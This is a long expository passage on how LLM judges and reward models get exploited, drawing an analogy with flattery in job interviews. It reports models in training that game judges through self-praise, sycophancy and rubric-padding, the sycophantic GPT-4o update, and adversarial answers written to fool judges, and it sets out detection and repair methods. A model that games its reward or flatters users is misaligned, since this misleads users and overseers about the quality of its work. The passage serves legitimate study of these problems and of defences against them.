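| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
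| General instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the model was slower to exploit features that were less common in good answers. It took longest to exploit self-praise in both tasks, so a short training run might have missed this weakness and made the judge look safe.

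Once exploitation began, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66 percent of the time and each of the other features at least 95 percent of the time. The format also spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This supports the emphasis on ease in the example above, although based on that example, the size of the bonus should have mattered more than it did.

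Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. In the same comparison on general instructions, however, the self-praising model did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge (10.5 compared with 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked style suited that judge.

### Sycophancy in reward models

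Wang and colleagues added biases on purpose, but reward models and LLM judges also have their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues list sycophancy among the known biases of such models, citing *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023. They suggest that models may learn this bias from training data in which people preferred sycophantic answers.

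Their own test used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, one more sycophantic than the other. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Four smaller reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

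The figure for human raters may understate how well flattery works on the person being flattered. These raters read compliments addressed to someone else, while chatbot users rate answers addressed to themselves. Observers in interview studies were in a similar position to these raters, and their ratings seemed less affected by ingratiation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly on such ratings. An update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, its responses validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

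According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the formula above, this would mean a larger b. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

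The pre-release checks partly relied on the same kind of evidence. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. An employer would make a similar mistake if it judged its interviews by how much the interviewers enjoyed them.

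OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a model's quality changes as it trains on a reward model's scores. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, quality first rises, then peaks and declines. Training past that peak is called overoptimization.

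Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when an LLM judge applied written rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

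A constant difference in severity can't explain why one judge's score fell while the other's rose. The answers had also visibly deteriorated by late in training, when they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every answer to a science question ran to the maximum length.

### Retraining the reward model

A developer can try to remove a bias from the reward model before using it to train the candidate. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from the training data in which neither had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected. They then trained the reward model on these counterfactual pairs to prefer the answer people had chosen. The closest counterpart for interviewers is frame-of-reference training, in which they practise on examples with known correct scores.

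The table shows how often reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters before and after this training. It includes only the features that have both figures.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and other structure | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% |
| Average of all five features | 39.4% | 32.5% |

The average improved because disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vague answers, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed.

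For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer less often than people did even before the training, and the training made them choose it less often still. That is a failure only if people's choices are the right standard. After the GPT-4o update, a developer may well want a reward model that chooses flattering answers less often than users do.

The pairs also have a weakness, because GPT-4o added the feature to the answer people had already rejected. The reward model could therefore often choose correctly for other reasons. Pairs that differ only in the compliment would more directly train the model not to reward it.

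### Rubrics and stronger judges

Another remedy is to replace a single learned score with a rubric. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model compare preferred and rejected answers, find the evidence that separated them and condense it into a short rubric for each prompt. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, judges with these rubrics were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. Five conventional reward models scored between 45 and 54 percent, about as well as guessing. The rubrics may not explain the whole gap, since a reward model that wrote out its reasoning but was not classed as rubric-based reached 76 percent.

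That benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, so it can't show how the judges would hold up if a model were trained on their scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but played no part in the training.

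At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of an answer's newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share of false credit rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward. The medical model trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on an outside benchmark, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

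Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for points the answer never stated, or for being roughly on the right topic. Interviewers give applicants undeserved credit in similar ways when they fill in the gaps in a vague story.

Even the strong judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics. When it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or other faults, so the model had learned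 to mention everything the rubrics listed.

### Changing the criteria

Employers can make coaching less useful by changing their questions. Yang and colleagues did something similar with rubric dropout, a method that ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each training step. As a result, a trick that satisfied one criterion no longer earned a reward every time. The method scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

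The table shows the stronger judge's scores. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and task | Best score without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
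| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised scores late in training in nearly every case, by up to 7 points, without extra calls to the judge. But it only slowed the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B model still lost 16.4 points from its peak on science questions, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60 percent was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

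Overlapping criteria weaken the method. Suppose one criterion asks for a clear structure and another for good organisation. If the software drops each with a probability of 50 percent, both disappear only 25 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the candidate can still raise its score with the same trick. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes both 50 percent of the time. This version scored higher than ordinary dropout on both tasks and at all three model sizes.

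An employer who draws questions from a fixed list has the same limitation, because a well-coached applicant can prepare for the whole list. Writing new criteria or replacing the judge during training would be closer to asking new questions. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues tried replacing the judge partway through a run.

### A held-out judge and an earlier stop

The table also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop training early. In all six rows, the best score without dropout is higher than both late scores with it, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have gained more than one who used dropout and kept training. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the stronger judge's scores were used both to choose the best moment and to measure the result, but on science questions the difference is at least 10 points.

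To find that moment, a developer needs a held-out judge, one whose scores aren't used in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so using it to score every answer is expensive, but using it every 20 steps is affordable. The training judge's own score can't replace the held-out judge's. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, the training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end, long after the panel's score had peaked.

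Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrows while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

Developers can also search the training records for signs that the candidate is exploiting the judge. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compared answers from early and late in training, without access to the separate bias scores. It detected the exploitation in all six runs and identified when it began to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six.

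Early stopping has no real counterpart in hiring, because an employer can't stop an applicant's coaching once it no longer improves their work. A held-out judge, however, resembles a second interviewer the applicant has had no chance to practise on.

The held-out judge has biases too, and using its scores to choose the best of 30 saved versions of a model will exploit them slightly. But this is selection, which in the worked example raised quality far more than it raised flattery. A bias that both judges share is more dangerous. If both score flattering answers higher, their scores can rise together while the answers get worse, and the developer will see no reason to stop training.

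## Checking a judge against outcomes and deliberate tests

If two judges both favor flattering answers, comparing them won't reveal the bias, so a developer also needs evidence from outside the judges. Employers look for such evidence in later job performance, but they usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and employees can flatter supervisors too.

### When the outcome is also a rating

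Peck and Levashina found that other-focused tactics, such as ingratiation, correlated more strongly with job performance ratings (corrected correlation 0.25) than with interview ratings (0.17). For self-focused tactics, the reverse was true (0.18, not statistically significant, for job performance and 0.24 for interviews). They had predicted this pattern. A supervisor has months of evidence about an employee's competence, so boasting adds little and may come across as arrogance, but flattery can keep making the supervisor like the employee.

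The 0.25 figure is less solid than its sample of 4,113 people suggests, because 3,725 of them must come from a single result. The other three results cover only 388 people. Barrick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between impression management of all kinds and job performance. Peck and Levashina's figure for all tactics is 0.24, but it includes the same large result. In the eight results where they could confirm that the person being impressed also gave the rating, the correlation was 0.16, almost the same as Barrick and colleagues found. The correlation for flattery alone may be higher, since the three small results average 0.28 after correction.

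Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, warn that likability can raise both interview and performance ratings and so make an interview look more valid than it is. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose the same people flatter their interviewers and their supervisors to the same degree, and flattery has nothing to do with how well they work. Then

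measured validity = part due to real performance + b × d

where b is flattery's correlation with the interview rating and d is its correlation with the supervisor's rating. With 0.17 and 0.25, flattery contributes about 0.04. That is roughly a fifth of the 0.19 that Sackett and colleagues estimated for unstructured interviews. If an employer then found a way to make its interviewers immune to flattery, the measured validity would fall from 0.19 to 0.15, although the interviews would now predict real performance slightly better. In practice, people who flatter interviewers and people who flatter supervisors overlap only partly, so the contribution is probably smaller.

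Developers face the same problem when they validate a judge against human preference labels, which record which of two answers a person preferred. Flattery may influence a chatbot user's thumbs-up, just as it may influence a supervisor's rating. If flattery correlated at 0.4 with both the judge's scores and users' ratings, the scores and ratings would correlate at 0.16 even if the judge couldn't recognise quality at all.

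Using labels from people who weren't part of the conversation, or having people check the facts before they see the whole reply, may reduce the problem. Neither helps if the developer wants the judge to reward some charm.

### Whether charm is part of the job

Researchers disagree about whether an applicant's charm should count in an interview rating. Some argue that it distorts ratings because some applicants use it more than others, which changes how they rank for reasons that may have nothing to do with the work. Others argue that presenting oneself well may be a social skill the job also needs, and that employers expect applicants to try to make a good impression.

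In *Shall we Continue or Stop Disapproving of Self-Presentation?*, Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues tested the question with 92 master's and doctoral students who were or had recently been employed. The students went through a simulated selection for a management trainee post, and their real supervisors rated their work. The students reported their own impression management after the interview, and trained coders rated it from video.

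| Correlation with | Self-reported tactics | Tactics coded from video |
|---|---|---|
| Interview score | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Supervisor's rating | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The tactics went with higher interview scores but not, to a statistically significant degree, with better performance ratings. This doesn't rule out a link with performance, because with 92 people a correlation of 0.15 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.34. The interview scores correlated at 0.22 with the supervisors' ratings. Statistically removing the influence of the self-reported tactics from the interview scores would lower this correlation to 0.18, and removing that of the coded tactics would leave it at 0.22. So impression management doesn't seem to have hurt the prediction here, and any help it gave was small. The scale included eleven tactics, such as covering things up, so these results don't isolate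 the effect of flattery.

Ingold and colleagues acknowledge that even a clear positive result would have two possible explanations. People who present themselves well may do better work, or they may just present themselves well to their supervisors.

As with first impressions, the answer probably depends on the job. Hough and Oswald argue that a test predicts best when it measures the same qualities as the outcome. They cite a study of medical schools in which tests of interpersonal judgment predicted performance at schools focused on patient care but not at those focused on basic science.

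One part of the dispute is easier to settle for an LLM judge. An employer has to guess whether charm in an interview will carry over to the job, but an LLM judge sees the work itself, such as a model's reply to a customer. The developer only has to decide whether warmth makes the reply better for its reader. Warmth helps when someone writes about a bereavement or a lost parcel, but it doesn't improve a mathematical proof.

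Telling warmth from sycophancy is harder. A useful test is to remove the friendly wording and check whether the remaining facts and advice are right. In the earlier example, a customer wanted to return headphones after 45 days to a shop with a 30-day limit. The reply "I'm sorry, I know that's disappointing, but the return period ended 15 days ago" passes this test, while a reply that grants the return to please the customer fails, however politely worded.

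The judge can then score correctness and warmth in separate calls, with the warmth score capped low enough that a third compliment adds nothing to the score. The developer should also look at the two scores separately before combining them. To choose a weight for warmth, the developer could compare equally correct replies and see whether the warmer ones lead to better results, such as fewer customers writing again because they didn't follow the advice.

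### Auditing the rubric

A rubric that separates warmth from correctness may still have loopholes. Roy and colleagues developed PReMISE, a method for writing, auditing and repairing rubrics meant for reuse across many tasks. Its audit has four tests.

The test of structure checks whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, contains no contradictions, can be answered from the prompt and response, is concrete enough to apply, and makes clear when it applies. Three LLM judges vote on each property.

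The reliability test checks whether different judges agree, whether one judge gives the same verdict when it repeats an evaluation, and whether scores stay stable when another model rewords the criterion.

The preference-fit test measures how well a judge using the rubric predicts which of two responses people preferred. It also checks whether the criteria apply to the tasks and each measure something different.

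The robustness test uses three models. An attacker reads a criterion and writes responses designed to score highly while violating its intent. The judge scores them from 0 to 10. A verifier, which doesn't see the judge's scores, then decides whether each high-scoring response is a real exploit or just a good response. The result is the Verified Fool Rate:

VFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[scoreᵢ ≥ τ] × Vᵢ

N is the number of attacks (500 per criterion), and τ is the threshold for a high score (7). The term in square brackets is 1 if response i reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. Vᵢ is 1 if the verifier confirmed an exploit and 0 otherwise. If 300 of 500 attacks score at least 7 and the verifier confirms 232 of those as exploits, the rate is 232/500, or 46.4 percent, which matches the average for the rubrics PReMISE first produced. The other 68 high-scoring responses don't count, because a response that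 deserves its score is not an exploit.

Roy and colleagues applied the audit to rubrics from six methods, using four collections of paired responses. No method did best on all four tests, and agreement between judges was a poor predictor of resistance to exploitation. This was clearest for two methods applied to the same collection. Inverse CAI condenses recorded preferences into a few principles, and AgentEval derives criteria from a description of the task. Agreement was 0.805 for Inverse CAI and 0.811 for AgentEval, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their rubrics had the same score for structure. Yet the attacker fooled the judge 68.7 percent of the time with the Inverse CAI rubric and 29.5 percent with the AgentEval one.

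A low rate doesn't always mean the rubric is good, however. A method called Auto-Rubric had the lowest average rate of the six, 29.7 percent, but its criteria applied to only 3 percent of prompts on average in the one collection where the researchers measured coverage, so the attacker had little to exploit. Roy and colleagues point out that concrete criteria have the opposite problem. If a criterion requires claims based on evidence, the attacker knows to add something that looks like a citation.

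### Repairing the rubric

When a criterion fails the robustness test, a model proposes new wording based on examples of the judge's mistakes. It can choose only from seven kinds of repair:

| Repair | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit when the criterion applies | Give 0 if the task doesn't call for code |
| Name what earns no credit | Ignore headings and lists that add no content |
| Cap the score | No more than 2 out of 5 if the response contains a false claim |
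| Split the criterion | Score helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately |
| Describe something observable | Replace "good reasoning" with stated assumptions and intermediate steps |
| Describe a known trick | Naming papers without discussing them isn't expertise |
| Stop other scores from compensating | Cap the total unless correctness reaches a minimum |

A revised criterion can have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming. The software keeps the revision only if it lowers the Verified Fool Rate on held-out examples. The stricter version also requires that agreement between judges not fall on those examples. A separate repair drops criteria that don't favour the preferred response often enough.

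| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Verified Fool Rate | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Repaired without losing agreement | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| Repaired for the lowest fool rate | 0.488 | 29.9% | 64.8% |
| Criteria selected for preference fit | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |

The stricter repairs cut the rate by more than a fifth and barely reduced agreement. They also left the accuracy of the predicted preferences almost unchanged, so a developer who validated the rubric only against preference labels would have had no reason to choose the repaired version.

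Selecting criteria for preference fit produced an average gain of 3.6 percentage points across four collections, but most of it came from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from an AI model. The average gain was about 10.5 points on UltraFeedback and about 1.3 on the three collections labeled by people. Selecting criteria this way also inherits any bias in the labels. If people tend to prefer flattering responses, it will keep a criterion that rewards flattery. Roy and colleagues say their method isn't meant for goals that should override people's preferences, and avoiding sycophancy is arguably such a goal.

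The Verified Fool Rate depends on a verifier that makes mistakes. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring responses, and the majority called 19 of them exploits. The verifier flagged 22, including 16 of those 19. Most of the six false alarms were technically correct responses that looked suspicious. The reported rates may therefore be somewhat too high, though this should affect the comparison before and after repair less than the rates themselves.

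The rates could also be too low for a judge used in training, because the attacker worked from the criterion's text and did not learn from its scores, as a model in training does. Roy and colleagues did not test the repaired rubrics in training. They also did not measure flattery separately, so adding a clause that denies credit for compliments is sensible but untested.

### Separating the judge from the answer

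Rasch analysis, a method from educational testing, can show which part of a rating comes from the judge. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine LLMs that rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. The method compares the probability of each rating with that of the rating one step below it:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability of rating k. In their study, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for any comment to get a high rating on that question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for step k of the scale. For an LLM judge, θ would be the quality of the answer and δ the difficulty of the criterion.

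All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did. Relative to this overall tendency, they were more likely to apply the general label of hate speech and mostly less likely to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. The largest disagreements with people suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally than people did. A single correction for severity would therefore make the ratings more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

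The analysis also tests whether the rating scale works. A comment should have to be more hateful to move a rating from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neutral" to "agree". On the questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so some middle ratings were never the most likely choice for any comment. Yet the models' agreement on the violence question was 0.758, which would normally look reassuring. The usual fix is to merge neighbouring ratings until each one is the most likely choice for some comments.

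Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give high ratings. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings fell by a factor of 1.84, enough to lower a 50 percent chance to 35 percent. These four models also scored lowest of the nine on a general capability index.

One part of the analysis would suit flattery well. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for the group that a comment attacked, to see whether each model was stricter or more lenient for some groups, and 82 of the 126 estimates differed significantly from zero. A developer could use the same term for flattering answers:

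log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

A β of −0.3 would mean that flattery multiplies the odds of the higher rating by exp(0.3), or about 1.35, after accounting for the judge's general severity. An accurate estimate of β depends on an accurate estimate of quality, θ. If θ comes from people who also favour flattery, their bias will hide the judge's. Pairs of answers that differ only in the flattery avoid this problem because both answers have the same quality.

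### A test procedure

Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it with a set of such pairs, using tasks that have a known correct answer. For each task, the developer writes a right answer and a wrong one, and makes three versions of each: a plain one, one with a flattering sentence, and one with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the neutral sentence raises the score as much as the flattering one, the cause is probably length. Because LLM judges don't respond equally to every tactic, the flattery should include compliments to the user, compliments to the judge, agreement with an opinion the user has expressed, and claims that the judge approved similar work before.

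The judge scores every version in a separate run, with the same prompt and settings as in real use. These invented averages show what the results might look like on a scale from 0 to 10, with compliments addressed to the user:

| Version | Correctness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Right, flattering | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Wrong, plain | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Wrong, flattering | 3.1 | 7.8 |

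The rise in the warmth score may be what the developer asked for. The correctness score shouldn't change, but it rises by 0.1 points for right answers and 0.7 for wrong ones. The overall average of 0.4 would hide that flattery mostly helps wrong answers. Compliments to the judge shouldn't raise either score, because they do nothing for the user.

The number of pairs needed depends on how small a shift matters:

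pairs = (2.8 × s / shift)²

where s is the standard deviation of the score differences within pairs. The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5 percent significance level. If s is 0.5, about 200 pairs are enough to detect a shift of 0.1 points, but a shift of 0.04 takes about 1,200. Right and wrong answers each need that many, since the effect may differ between them.

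A shift in the average matters most when it changes decisions, so the developer should also count errors. Suppose the judge passes 10 of 200 wrong answers in their plain version and 24 in their flattering version, with 16 going from fail to pass and 2 from pass to fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 760 tests. The same count for right answers shows whether flattery has made the judge more lenient in general or worse at telling right from wrong.

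Fixed sentences test only the flattery the developer thought of. A second model can find other weaknesses by reading the rubric and writing wrong answers designed to pass, as in PReMISE. People should check a sample of the answers that pass, because the second model will sometimes write a good answer by accident.

Where an objective outcome exists, the developer should also compare the judge with it. Software can run the code a model wrote, and a shop can check whether a customer got the refund its policy allows. Customer satisfaction is a weaker check because it has the same fault as a supervisor's rating. A customer who has just been falsely promised a refund may be happier than one who was correctly refused. If the judge agrees well with satisfaction ratings but poorly with what the policy allows, it has probably learned to reward answers that please. For advice or essays with no clear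 outcome, experts can check individual claims without seeing the compliments around them.

The developer should keep the matched answers as a fixed set and rescore them whenever the judge, its prompt or its rubric changes, because a new version of a judge can score the same work quite differently. The developer should track the flattery bonus as well as the average score, because correcting the average doesn't remove the bonus. The set has to stay out of the training data of both the judge and the models it evaluates. New kinds of flattery, such as those found in the evaluated model's highest-scoring outputs, can go into a second set so that results on the original remain comparable across versions.
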